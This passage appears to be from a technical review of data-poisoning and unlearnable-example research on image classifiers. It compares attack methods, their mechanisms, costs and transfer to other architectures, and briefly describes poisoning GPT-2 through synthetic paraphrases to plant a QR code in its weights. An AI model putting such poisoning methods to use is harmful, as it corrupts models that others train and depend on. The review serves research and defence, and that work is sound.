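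The attacker could use any valid pixel values and change the labels, including to mixtures such as 60% "cat" and 40% "truck". An annotator could notice either kind of change, so the result can't be compared directly with the success of MetaPoison or gradient matching. We also can't infer from it how far accuracy would fall if the poisons had to look normal. Engstrom and colleagues didn't measure how much of the drop came from the labels rather than the pixels.

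### Why gradient cancelling did so much worse in the rerun

Lu and colleagues had reported a drop of 13.73 points for gradient cancelling, almost as large as the 14 points for metagradient descent. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to pixel range. The original attack could give pixels values outside the valid range for an image, which an attacker who publishes ordinary image files cannot do. As the one-weight example suggests, a few poisons may need such extreme values to cancel the gradient of a large clean dataset.

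Lu and colleagues had tested this themselves on MNIST by clipping the poisons to the range of the clean data. With 3% poisons, clipping reduced the accuracy drop from about 23 to 11 points for logistic regression and from 9.55 to 5.87 points for a convolutional network.

The pixel range matters, but clipping only roughly halved the effect on MNIST, while the CIFAR-10 rerun lost more than nine-tenths of it. The rerun also used a different network and a shorter training routine, which may explain some of the additional loss. Replacing images instead of adding them probably doesn't explain it, since Lu and colleagues found almost no difference between the two.

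The comparison also favours metagradient descent because the metagradient attack optimised the labels, whereas Lu and colleagues tested gradient cancelling without changing them. There is good evidence that metagradients produce a strong attack, but the size of their advantage over gradient cancelling is less certain.

Other researchers have since reported large drops in accuracy with a different method. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* starts from a gradient that would harm the network and constructs training examples that produce it. In the worst case, poisoning as little as 1% of the data reduced networks to random-level performance. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) also uses inverted gradients, and reports that adding 200 examples could leave accuracy 10% lower after five epochs. The damage does not always last. In one case, accuracy stayed at 86–87% through the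 fourth epoch, then rose to about 94–95% in the fifth.

### Cheaper curvature

Unrolling a full run with REPLAY avoids the inverse Hessian, but each update takes as much computation as several runs. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, by Liao, Dangel and Yu, instead reduces the computation needed for implicit differentiation. It uses Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC), which replaces the Hessian with a structured approximation that is easy to invert.

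It treats each layer separately and ignores interactions between layers. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the full block of the Hessian has about 69 billion entries. KFAC approximates it with two matrices of 512 by 512, or about 524,000 entries in all. One matrix, *C*, describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other, *G*, does the same for the gradients at its outputs. If *V* is the layer's part of the vector that the attacker wants to multiply by the inverse Hessian, the approximate answer is

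$$G^{-1}\, V\, C^{-1}$$

The attacker only has to invert the two small matrices, and adds a small constant to the diagonal of each so that the inverses exist even where the loss surface is flat.

Liao and colleagues put KFAC into total gradient descent ascent in place of the conjugate-gradient calculation, again with 3% of poisons.

| Network and dataset | Drop with conjugate gradient | Drop with KFAC | Time |
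|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 2.78 points | 5.40 points | 0.7 → 0.4 hours |
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 1.48 points | 3.99 points | 7.3 → 3.2 hours |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 2.04 points | 3.44 points | 21.5 → 6.2 hours |

KFAC can beat conjugate gradient even though it only approximates the Hessian, while conjugate gradient uses the true one. Conjugate gradient is also approximate if the attacker stops it after a few iterations, and it converges slowly when the loss surface is much steeper in some directions than in others. In a linear regression with 500 weights and 100 data points, ten iterations of conjugate gradient left an error of 7.8%, compared with 0.8% for KFAC. That test favoured KFAC, whose structure matches the Hessian of a linear regression exactly.

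It is clearer that KFAC poisoning saves time than that it does more damage. Lu and colleagues originally reported a 4.29-point drop in accuracy for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, more than either figure in the rerun, although their network was also more accurate to begin with. Liao and colleagues did not test KFAC poisoning on a ResNet, so it is unclear whether it would approach the 14-point drop from metagradient descent.

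They also used KFAC to make unlearnable examples. A ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed images reached 42.33% accuracy, against 78.23% for the conjugate-gradient version of the attack. Error-minimising noise lowered accuracy further, to 32.71%, and took less than half an hour, compared with 3.8 hours for KFAC. A more accurate gradient through training therefore seems most useful to an attacker with a small budget.

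Researchers have also used metagradients to design training data for language models. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) used them as rewards to train a text generator that paraphrased Wikipedia articles. Training GPT-2 on these paraphrases in the ordinary way embedded a QR code in its weights.

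## What the perturbations teach a network, and whether a trained surrogate is needed

A network trained on unlearnable examples usually fits its training set very well but fails on clean images. The most common explanation is that it has learned the noise.

### Noise that predicts the label

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the labels in the training data but not elsewhere, such as the grass in most photographs of cows. In an unlearnable dataset, the noise can be the shortcut. If the noise on birds differs consistently from the noise on dogs, a network may learn that difference more easily than the shape of a bird. The training loss then falls, leaving little gradient for learning about the pictures themselves. Clean test images have no noise, so the shortcut is useless on them.

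Feng and colleagues tested this by giving their Deep Confuse victims only the noise, without the pictures.

| Dataset | Accuracy on clean test images | Accuracy on the noise for those images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.25% | 95.15% |
| Two-class ImageNet | 54.2% | 93.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 28.77% | 72.98% |

The victims had not trained on these noise patterns, which the generator made from the test images. The generator receives an image without its label, so it must recognise the image's class to produce noise typical of that class. Some of the errors on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from the generator rather than the victim.

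Feng and colleagues suggest that deep networks respond roughly linearly to their input. The score for a perturbed image would then be close to the clean image's score plus the noise's score, and the noise would account for most of the drop in training loss. They also plotted the features in the victim's last hidden layer along the directions in which the perturbed training images varied most. The clean test images did not separate by class in this plot.

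Yu and colleagues found that the noise from several methods is almost linearly separable, meaning that a linear classifier can sort it by class. They then made linearly separable noise without using a neural network, and it did as much harm as the optimised kinds. This is strong evidence for the shortcut account, because the synthetic noise was not optimised to damage a network and only had to be easy to link to the label.

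*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* tests whether the victim network follows the noise when the noise and the picture disagree. The experimenters added noise from one training image to a randomly chosen test image and checked whether the network predicted the label associated with the noise. It did so 88.49% of the time for neural tangent noise, described below, and 96.36% for the paper's own method. The figure was only 17.97% for robust error-minimising noise, although a linear classifier can sort that noise by class with 93% accuracy. So a victim doesn't necessarily use a linear pattern in the noise.

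### The mutual-information account

Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, argue that linear shortcuts are an incomplete explanation. They look at the victim's features instead. Let *Z* be the features that the trained victim computes for a clean image, and *Z*′ the features for its perturbed version. Their mutual information is

$$I(Z, Z') = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(z, z')}{p(z)\,p(z')}\right]$$

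The mutual information between clean and perturbed features is zero if they are independent and grows the more one reveals about the other. The victim network classifies perturbed images well. If the clean features depended closely on the perturbed ones, it would also classify clean images well, so effective noise has to weaken that dependence.

Zhu and colleagues support this with a theorem. Under several assumptions, including that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution,

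$$R_{\text{clean}} \le R_{\text{perturbed}} - 4\,I(Z, Z') + 4H(Y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(Z, Z')$$

Here the two *R*'s are the victim's expected errors on clean and perturbed images, *H*(*Y*) is the entropy of the labels, and *d* measures how differently the two sets of features are distributed. Lower mutual information raises the right-hand side, but this is only an upper bound on the clean error, so the error itself need not rise.

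The experiments are better evidence. Mutual information is hard to estimate for high-dimensional features, so the researchers estimated it by projecting the features onto 2,000 random directions and using histograms. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the estimate was 0.712 with clean training data and 0.675 with random noise, which hardly affected accuracy. It was 0.640 with error-minimising noise, which lowered accuracy to 24.17%. Three other estimators gave different values but a similar pattern.

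Across ten kinds of noise, the loss of mutual information had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the loss of accuracy. Linear separability was much more weakly correlated with the loss of accuracy, at 0.03 when measured on the noise alone and 0.28 when measured on the perturbed images. However, the 0.78 includes harmless random noise, which the other two figures leave out. Without random noise, the correlation for mutual information is 0.70 over the same nine methods. Without the researchers' own method as well, which they designed to lower mutual information, it is 0.57 over eight methods, too few to rule out chance.

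They also added a term to error-minimising noise to lower mutual information directly, which cut the victim's accuracy from 24.17% to 15.62%. Their own method goes further by pulling together the features of images in the same class, and it left accuracy at 9.95%, about the level of guessing. But a linear classifier can sort its noise with 99.89% accuracy, so this result fits the shortcut account equally well.

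The derivation of that method has a gap. The mutual information between the clean features *Z* and the perturbed features *Z*′ equals *H*(*Z*′) − *H*(*Z*′|*Z*), the uncertainty about the perturbed features minus the uncertainty that remains once the clean features are known. Pulling the perturbed features together lowers the first term, and the paper treats the second as constant. But halving every perturbed feature, which also pulls them together, would lower both terms by the same amount and leave the mutual information unchanged.

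### Where the two accounts disagree

The clearest disagreement is about autoregressive noise, in which each class has its own rule for calculating a noise pixel from its neighbours. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a linear classifier could fit only 42% of this noise, and it fitted the perturbed images no better than clean ones (48% for both). The noise still lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy to 17.41%, so noise can work without being linearly separable.

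Autoregressive noise is still a shortcut for the victim network, though not a linear one. In the test with exchanged noise, a network trained on autoregressive noise predicted the noise's label 99.52% of the time. A convolutional network compares neighbouring pixels, so it can detect a rule that a linear classifier misses.

Zhu and colleagues also point out that linear classifiers lose little accuracy from training on unlearnable examples. With error-minimising noise, a linear model's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 39.13% to 32.09%, while a ResNet-18 lost 70 points. The linear model's smaller loss would be odd if a linear pattern were the whole explanation. Zhu and colleagues argue that it loses less because it has no hidden layers to amplify a small perturbation, so the clean and perturbed features stay close. The linear model also started with much lower accuracy, so it had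 less to lose.

The mutual-information account has difficulty explaining the effect of adversarial training. With a bound of 8, adversarial training raised accuracy on data with error-minimising noise from 24.17% to 84.57%, but the loss of mutual information relative to clean data hardly changed, at 0.072 before and 0.073 after. Random noise also caused a larger loss under adversarial training, which partly explains why the total loss did not fall. But after subtracting the loss due to random noise, about 60% of the gap remained, while almost all of the harm to accuracy had gone.

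The two accounts are compatible if shortcuts can be nonlinear. A victim that relies on the noise will compute different features when the noise is missing, which lowers the mutual information. On this reading, the shortcut causes both the damage and the loss of information, but the size of the loss does not always match the damage.

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* proposes another mechanism, that the noise makes the whole network behave more linearly. It measures linearity by vulnerability to a one-step evasion attack. When half the training set was perturbed, changing test pixels by 1 on the 0 to 255 scale reduced the victim's accuracy by 10 to 25 percentage points more than it reduced the accuracy of a network trained only on the clean half. Autoregressive noise had one of the largest effects. These results are weak evidence for linearity, since a network that relies on faint patterns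 should be easy to fool with faint changes whether or not it is linear.

### When some of the images are clean

A shortcut that covers only some of the training images does not stop the victim learning from the rest. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* explains this through gradients. If the average gradients on clean and perturbed images are at right angles, then one small training step changes the clean loss by about

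$$-\eta\,(1-\alpha)\,\lVert \nabla L_{\text{clean}} \rVert^2$$

where η is the learning rate and α is the perturbed share of the data. The clean loss still falls, only more slowly. This is the opposite of gradient matching, where the attacker needs the poisons' gradients to line up with another gradient. In the paper's CIFAR-10 tests, adding 45,000 perturbed images helped the victim less than adding 5,000 clean ones.

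*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an exception. Training on half of CIFAR-10 gave 91.16% accuracy. Adding the other half with error-minimising noise raised accuracy to 92.51%. Adding it with the paper's own noise instead lowered accuracy to 69.68%, so those images were harmful rather than merely useless.

Their method is designed to raise the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve given how much the classes overlap. For each image, they estimate the probability of every class from the labels of images with similar ResNet-18 features. They then change the pixels, within a bound of 8, to lower the highest probability. This makes the images ambiguous, unlike error-minimising noise, which makes them easy to fit.

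The rise in estimated Bayes error from 5.7% to 24.5% can't by itself explain why a victim trained only on the perturbed images reached just 28.12% accuracy on clean ones. The proof guarantees only that the estimate will not fall, and doesn't cover a victim's accuracy. Fowl and colleagues also moved images towards other classes, but adding their perturbed half to a clean half made no real difference. The 28.12% result needs an independent rerun.

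### What targeted poisons teach

A shortcut that links noise to label cannot explain a targeted attack, because the target image has no added noise. The poisons are also usually 1% of the training set or less, so the shortcut would not help the network classify the rest.

Huang and colleagues describe MetaPoison as steering the victim's weights. Many sets of weights give a low training loss, and the poisons push training towards one that also misclassifies the target. This fits the feature plots described earlier, in which the target crossed the decision boundary without colliding with any poison.

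Those plots came from fine-tuning. For training from scratch, the best evidence is the gradient alignment measured in *Witches' Brew*.

### Replacing the trained surrogate

If fully perturbed datasets work by teaching the network shortcuts, the owner may not need to simulate the victim's training. Researchers have tried several simpler ways to make the noise.

Fowl and colleagues perturb every training image against a single frozen network. In their targeted version, the perturbations make that network assign each image to another class. A picture of a dog might carry faint features of a cat while still labelled "dog", so the victim learns to treat those features as signs of a dog. According to *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, this attack fails with 20 optimisation steps per image but works with 250. That may explain why Huang, Ma and colleagues found that noise made to raise the loss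 did little harm.

**A kernel formula.** Yuan and Wu's neural tangent generalisation attack keeps the bilevel problem but replaces the surrogate's training with a formula. It relies on a result about infinitely wide networks, whose training depends only on the neural tangent kernel:

$$K(x_i, x_j) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta)^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta f(x_j;\theta)\big]$$

The kernel is large when a training step on one image also strongly changes the network's output for the other. For squared-error loss, the average prediction on validation images after training for time *t* is

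$$\bar f_t = K_{VD}\, K_{DD}^{-1}\big(I - e^{-\eta t K_{DD}}\big)\, Y_D$$

where *V* stands for the validation images, *D* for the training images and *Y*_D for their labels. The owner differentiates this expression with respect to the training pixels, so no network has to be trained. Real networks have finite width and change their features as they learn, so the formula only approximates them.

The May 2026 review by Hapuarachchi and Xiong found that newer methods have overtaken the neural tangent attack. The pretrained ResNet50 reached 55.32% accuracy with neural tangent noise, 47.30% with synthetic noise, 32.21% with a method that changes a single pixel in each image, chosen by class, and 30.76% with error-minimising noise. The neural tangent attack beat noise from a fixed network that only raises the loss, which left accuracy at 76.56%. In a test cited by the review, the neural tangent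 attack took 5.2 hours and the fixed network took about half an hour.

**A linear classifier.** *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* trains a linear classifier on the clean images and then chooses each perturbation δ to minimise

$$\lambda\, L_{\text{CE}}\big(f(\delta), y\big) + (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x-\delta), u\big)$$

The first term makes the perturbation alone predict the correct label *y*. The second makes the classifier's prediction for *x* − δ close to *u*, the uniform distribution over classes, so that the picture offers little linear evidence of its label. The owner publishes *x* − δ, and the victim can learn the label from the subtracted pattern. With λ = 0.9, the method mostly adds this shortcut and partly removes the picture's own linear evidence.

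**No surrogate at all.** The synthetic noise of Yu and colleagues and the autoregressive noise need no network or classifier.

The table compares these methods in the linear paper's own tests. The victim was a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with random crops and flips, and it reached 91.45% accuracy on clean data. Self-ensemble protection, included for comparison, uses networks saved at several points in a training run.

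| Noise | Surrogate | Victim's accuracy | Time to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | Network updated in turn with the noise | 24.82% | 28 minutes |
| Robust error-minimising | Adversarially trained network | 23.24% | 15 hours |
| Fowl and colleagues, targeted version | One fixed network | 19.11% | 11 hours |
| Self-ensemble protection | Saved networks from one run | 8.94% | 7 hours |
| Neural tangent | Kernel formula | 30.22% | Not given |
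| Linear | Linear classifier | 12.87% | 41 seconds |
| Autoregressive | None | 17.57% | 4 hours |
| Synthetic | None | 23.92% | 2.5 seconds |

The bounds differ somewhat. Synthetic and autoregressive noise had a limit of 1 on the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, with pixel values between 0 and 1, while the other methods used the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a length of about 1.74, so synthetic and autoregressive noise were smaller overall but could change individual pixels by more.

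Small differences between the accuracies mean little. Zhu and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for longer and with a higher learning rate, and got 11.21% for the fixed network and 23.11% for neural tangent noise, both seven or eight points lower than in the table. The fixed network's time is also far above the half hour in the review, probably because the settings differed. These discrepancies don't change the main result that noise made in seconds is about as harmful as noise made in hours.

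### A shortcut for attacks on linear models

In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Vascon and colleagues asked a similar question about attackers who add a limited number of poisons to the training data of linear classifiers. The bilevel attacks they compared against retrain the classifier repeatedly. They instead put each poison where images of one class are most densely packed, and give it another class's label.

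The attacker estimates the density at a point *x*ₚ by adding up its similarity to known images of the chosen class:

$$P(x_p \mid y_t) \propto \sum_{x} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_p - x\rVert^2}{h}\right)$$

where *h* sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. They build the poison as a weighted sum of a few real images and adjust only the weights to raise the density. About 15 images were enough for MNIST and 30 for CIFAR-10, so the attacker optimises 30 numbers instead of 3,072. They need neither the victim's training set nor its model.

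In one test, a logistic regression classifier learned to tell frogs from ships using 300 CIFAR-10 images. The simple attack made 75 poisons in 9 seconds, while the bilevel attack took 16,851 seconds (4.7 hours). For a support vector machine, the times were 7 and 116 seconds. The simple attack lowered accuracy by about as much as the bilevel attacks, and by more when the classifiers had a weak penalty on large weights.

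An exact solution of the bilevel problem would score at least as well as any simple rule on the bilevel objective. Bilevel attacks can still do worse than a simple rule because they use gradient ascent, which can stop at a poor solution, and because they maximise the loss rather than the number of mistakes. Cinà and colleagues illustrate this difference with two clusters of points, where the bilevel objective is highest in a far corner but their rule puts the poison in the middle of a cluster.

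The rule probably won't work on deep networks. It works on a linear classifier because the classifier can't fit mislabelled points without moving its boundary for all the other points. A deep network can memorise the mislabelled points, which may be why mislabelled digits did so little harm in the tests by Lu and colleagues. The rule also can't be used in a clean-label attack, because its poisons have wrong labels.

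### When simulated training is worth the computation

Simulating the victim's training is rarely worthwhile for making a whole dataset unlearnable. Deep Confuse takes days and the KFAC method hours, while a linear classifier produces more harmful noise in under a minute. A trained surrogate is more useful if the owner expects adversarial training. Adversarial training with a bound of 4 brought a victim of the linear method back to 83.36% accuracy, close to the 86.41% it reached on clean data. Deep Confuse can also let the owner choose which mistakes the victim makes, which requires more than a shortcut.

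Targeted attacks on networks trained from scratch need a trained surrogate, because the attacker has to know which weight changes would make the network give the target a different label. The attacker doesn't seem to need to simulate further training steps, since gradient matching skips this and still beat MetaPoison in the *Witches' Brew* comparison.

The case for simulating the whole training run is strongest when an attacker wants to lower overall accuracy by poisoning a few per cent of the data. Most of the training images are clean, so a shortcut in the poisoned images has little effect on the rest. Under equal pixel limits, metagradient descent lowered accuracy far more than gradient cancelling, which does not simulate training. However, metagradient descent also optimised the labels, which may account for part of the gap.

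## Transfer to victim models trained differently

Most of the success rates so far come from victims that closely resembled the surrogate. *Witches' Brew*, for example, assumes the attacker knows the victim's architecture, though not its starting weights, the order of its minibatches or its data augmentation. A real attacker may know less.

### Random seeds and training settings

The smallest difference in training is a new random seed, and any attack on networks trained from scratch has to work despite it. Huang and colleagues also tested MetaPoison against victims with different training settings. They made poisoned dog images on the six-layer convolutional network, using a learning rate of 0.1, minibatches of 125 images and no regularisation (measures against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights). They then trained victims of the same architecture with other learning rates,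 batch sizes and regularisers. They used 30 victims for each of ten target bird images, with a poison budget of 1%. Large changes in learning rate or batch size reduced the success rate somewhat, as did random crops and flips, but none of them came close to stopping the attack.

Gradient matching is more sensitive than MetaPoison to differences in the victim's training. It lost most of its success when the attacker didn't simulate the victim's augmentation, though using eight surrogates recovered much of it. MetaPoison's surrogates were also trained without augmentation, but there were 24 of them.

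The length of training may matter too. In *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) reran gradient matching against ResNet-18 victims trained for 160 epochs. With a bound of 16 and a 1% budget, it succeeded in 72.9% of attempts, compared with the 90% that *Witches' Brew* reported for victims trained for 40 epochs. The paper attributes the gap to the longer training, which is a little surprising because a victim that trains for longer also takes more steps on the poisons.

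Metagradient poisons lose part of their effect when the victim's training routine changes. Engstrom and colleagues' poisons lowered the accuracy of their specially smoothed network by about 14 points, but a victim has no reason to adopt the smoothing changes. With an ordinary training routine, the same poisons lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%, about 70% of the drop in the smoothed network.

### A different architecture

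Huang and colleagues made MetaPoison poisons on each of three architectures and tested them on the other two. Poisons made on ResNet20 worked in more than 70% of attempts on the other architectures, about the same as the 72% they achieved on ResNet20. Poisons made on VGG13 did much worse on ResNet20 than poisons made on ResNet20 did on VGG13.

The paper suggests that the cause is batch normalisation, which ResNet20 has and VGG13 lacks. Batch normalisation may act as a regulariser while the attacker makes the poisons, so that the poisons overfit less to the surrogate. But VGG13 also lacks ResNet20's skip connections, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Adding batch normalisation to the VGG13 surrogate would be a simple test. Whatever the cause, the attacker can choose the surrogate architecture whose poisons transfer best.

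Gradient matching loses more of its effectiveness in transfer. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) made poisons on a ResNet-18 with the usual bound of 8 and a 1% budget, then trained three kinds of victim from scratch. The attack succeeded in 45% of 100 trials on ResNet-18, 25% on MobileNetV2 (a small network designed for phones) and 8% on VGG11. With a bound of 16, He and colleagues got 73.1%, 68.5% and 42.9% on the same three architectures. The larger bound seems to help the attack transfer, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

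Noise that covers the whole dataset transfers more easily. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with Deep Confuse's noise reached only 31.10% accuracy, although the noise was made on a much shallower classifier with five convolutional layers. Victims that matched the surrogate reached 28.77%.

### A commercial service

Google's Cloud AutoML trained image classifiers for customers, who uploaded a dataset and chose how much training time to buy but couldn't see the architecture or settings. Huang and colleagues uploaded CIFAR-10 with the poisoned dog images they had already made using ResNet20. They trained 20 models, two for each of ten target bird images, and bought one node-hour for each model.

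With a poison budget of 0.5%, at least four of the 20 attacks succeeded (more than 15%), and accuracy on other images hardly changed. Four successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 44%, so the test shows that the attack can work on an unknown system but gives little information about how often it does. As in the other MetaPoison tests, the attacker had the full dataset and could recolour the poisons.

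### The same attacks under equal conditions

Researchers had tested the earlier attacks under such different conditions that their success rates couldn't be compared. Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced each attack roughly as its inventors had tested it, then changed one condition at a time. Each figure below is the success rate over 100 trials with random targets and classes. Convex polytope, the attack from *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, surrounds the target with poisons in feature space.

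| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original test | 92% | 88% |
| Augmentation in pretraining, Adam optimiser | 42% | 37% |
| Augmentation in pretraining, ordinary gradient descent | 51% | 12% |
| Perturbation bound of 8 | 7% | 80% |
| Pretraining on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10 | 16% | 100% |
| Victim with an unfamiliar architecture | 4% | 16% |
| Target image flipped left to right | 7% | 40% |

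The original feature-collision attack had no fixed bound on pixel changes. It altered one cat image so much that the cat was no longer recognisable, so the attack barely qualified as clean-label. With a bound of 8, the method nearly stopped working.

Convex polytope and feature collision attacks also fail on unfamiliar architectures for different reasons. Convex polytope poisons made on ResNet-18 worked in 88% of trials on ResNet-18 but 16% on MobileNetV2, so they transfer badly. Feature collision scored 4% when the surrogate was an AlexNet variant and the victim a ResNet-18, but it also scored 4% in a separate test on ResNet-18 victims where the surrogate was apparently ResNet-18 too. ResNet-18 therefore seems hard for feature collision even when the attacker knows the architecture.

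The victim's choice of optimiser matters, but its effect depends on the attack. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) are significantly harder to poison than those trained with Adam. Their figures support this for convex polytope but not for feature collision, which did better against SGD. In He and colleagues' tests, gradient matching succeeded slightly more often against Adam (80.2%) than against SGD (73.1%).

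Most feature-collision attacks failed when the target image was mirrored, which supports the NeurIPS reviewer's objection that a real system takes a new picture each time.

Poison budgets are hard to compare across experiments because the same percentage can favour different attacks at different dataset sizes. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the budget at 1% and varied the size of the dataset. With 5 poisons in 500 images, convex polytope succeeded in every trial and feature collision in 46%. With 500 poisons in 50,000 images, convex polytope succeeded in 26% of trials and feature collision in 78%.

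A proposed common benchmark fixes the datasets and poison budgets, chooses targets at random, and sets a perturbation bound of 8. In its fine-tuning test, the victim takes a network pretrained on CIFAR-100, freezes everything but the last layer, and trains that layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, of which 25 are poisons. The attacker has either the victim's pretrained network or only a different one.

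| Attack | Fine-tuning, known network | Fine-tuning, unfamiliar network | From scratch, average of three architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | Not tested | Not tested | 26% |

(For the fine-tuning tests, the paper's appendix gives lower figures for the first two attacks, with 16% and 24% on the known network.)

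Under these conditions, convex polytope outperformed feature collision, although it had done worse in the original set-ups. On TinyImageNet, feature collision was again the stronger of the two, with a success rate of 49% against 14% for convex polytope when the attacker had the victim's network. Bullseye polytope was by far the strongest attack on a known network, but it lost most of its advantage when the network was unknown.

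When victims were trained from scratch, gradient matching was the only attack that worked on CIFAR-10, but on TinyImageNet, bullseye polytope succeeded in 11 of 25 trials and gradient matching in 8, with the same architecture for surrogate and victim. Although the difference between 11 and 8 could easily be chance, bullseye polytope's 11 successes show that feature-space methods can evidently work against some networks trained from scratch. The benchmark did not include MetaPoison, so its results can't show whether differentiating through a few training steps makes poisons transfer better.

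### Optimising against the worst nearby model

Poisons that work on one training run may fail on another, so He and colleagues try to make them work even on the least favourable result. Ideally, the attacker would consider every set of weights that fits the poisoned data well, find the one with the highest adversarial loss, and choose poisons that lower that loss. Searching all those weights is impossible for a deep network, so they search only a small neighbourhood of one trained model:

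$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \max_{\lVert v \rVert \le \rho} \; A\big(\hat\theta(\delta) + v\big)$$

Here *v* is a change to the weights, and ρ, set to 0.05, limits its length. The name "sharpness-aware" comes from a training method designed to reach flat regions of the training loss, where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. The attacker looks for poisons that make the adversarial loss low throughout such a region.

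They approximate the worst *v* with a single step up the adversarial loss:

$$\hat v = \rho\, \frac{\nabla A(\theta)}{\lVert \nabla A(\theta) \rVert}$$

In the earlier example of gradient matching, ∇*A* was (4, 3), which has length 5. With ρ = 0.05, the worst nearby step is (0.04, 0.03), which raises the adversarial loss by about 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. The attacker then computes the gradient of *A* at the new weights and matches the poisons' gradient to it instead of to the original one. If *A* has a second derivative of 20 along the first weight and is linear along the second, the new gradient is (4 + 20 × 0.04, 3), or (4.8, 3). Matching this gradient shifts the poisons' effect towards the first weight, along which *A* increases fastest.

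Gradient matching keeps the surrogate's weights fixed, so the poisons don't affect θ or *v*, and the calculation doesn't involve a poisoned model. The attacker makes one adjustment to the direction that the poisons should imitate, which takes very little extra computation, and then proceeds as before.

It still raised the success rate against ResNet-18. With a 1% budget and a bound of 8, the rate rose from 35.4% to 48.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.1% to 86.8% on CIFAR-100. He and colleagues repeated each experiment 50 times. If each repetition was a single success or failure, the standard errors would be up to 7 percentage points, rather than the roughly 3 that the paper reports, and some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. However, the success rate rose in all twelve combinations of dataset, bound and budget.

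The next table shows how well the poisons transferred from ResNet-18 to other victim models on CIFAR-10, with a bound of 16. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and learns which to combine, whereas a convolutional network slides small filters over the image.

| Victim | Gradient matching | With the sharpness-aware change |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 68.5% | 75.2% |
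| VGG11 | 42.9% | 47.6% |
| Pretrained vision transformer | 36.2% | 41.5% |

The gain is 5 to 7 points for every victim, including the one that shares the surrogate's architecture. VGG11's success rate is 59% of ResNet-18's with or without the change. So the method seems to make poisons stronger in general, with little sign that it makes them less dependent on the architecture.

He and colleagues compared their method with averaging over several architectures and random initialisations, which takes more computation. Their method had a higher success rate than small ensembles and a similar one to larger ensembles, which took far longer.

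The same idea works for unlearnable examples. Before each update of the error-minimising noise, the owner moves the surrogate's weights slightly in the direction that raises its loss. This lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 victims from 21.2% to 10.9% and of VGG11 victims from 35.3% to 20.2%. The pretrained transformer's accuracy fell less, from 40.6% to 36.5%.

### Unlearnable examples on newer architectures

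Zhu and colleagues tested unlearnable versions of CIFAR-10 on a wide range of victim models. The table gives accuracy on clean test images. ViT-B is a vision transformer, LeNet-5 is a small convolutional network from the 1990s, and the last column is for a network with three fully connected layers.

| Training data | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | LeNet-5 | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
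| Clean | 94.45% | 95.16% | 90.92% | 80.68% | 62.12% |
| Error-minimising noise | 24.17% | 23.57% | 27.35% | 26.30% | 28.54% |
| Noise from a fixed network | 11.21% | 11.66% | 24.21% | 31.38% | 61.03% |
| Autoregressive noise | 17.41% | 15.28% | 24.16% | 73.33% | 62.02% |
| Zhu and colleagues' noise | 9.95% | 9.98% | 15.51% | 10.80% | 14.16% |

All the optimised noise came from a ResNet-18 surrogate, and it was almost as effective against the deeper ResNet-50. The transformer learned a little more from the perturbed images than the ResNets did, but far less than it learned from clean ones. Two of the methods were least effective against the simplest victims. A fully connected network apparently doesn't learn the rule in autoregressive noise, so it learns from the images as usual.

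Zhu and colleagues attribute the resistance of linear models to their lack of layers to amplify the noise. This explanation also fits LeNet-5, which reached 73.33% accuracy with autoregressive noise despite having convolutional filters. It doesn't fit error-minimising noise, which harmed shallow networks nearly as much as deep ones in absolute accuracy. Evidently, some patterns are simple enough for any network to learn, while others need a particular kind of network.

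*FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to architectures that work quite differently from a ResNet, including MLP-Mixer, which combines image patches through fully connected layers, and Swin, a transformer that compares patches within local windows. Error-minimising noise made on ResNet-18 left MLP-Mixer with 11.71% accuracy, ConvNeXt (a modernised convolutional network) with 15.39% and Swin with 24.22%. A related method, Transferable Unlearnable Examples, was less effective against Swin, leaving it with 49.79% accuracy.

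Cai and colleagues train their own noise generator to spread its perturbations over both coarse shapes and fine detail, mainly so that blurring won't remove them. These perturbations also transferred best, reducing accuracy to 16% or less on every architecture they tried. These results are stronger than any targeted attack has achieved across architectures, but in every case the owner had perturbed the whole training set.

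### Victims that start from pretrained weights

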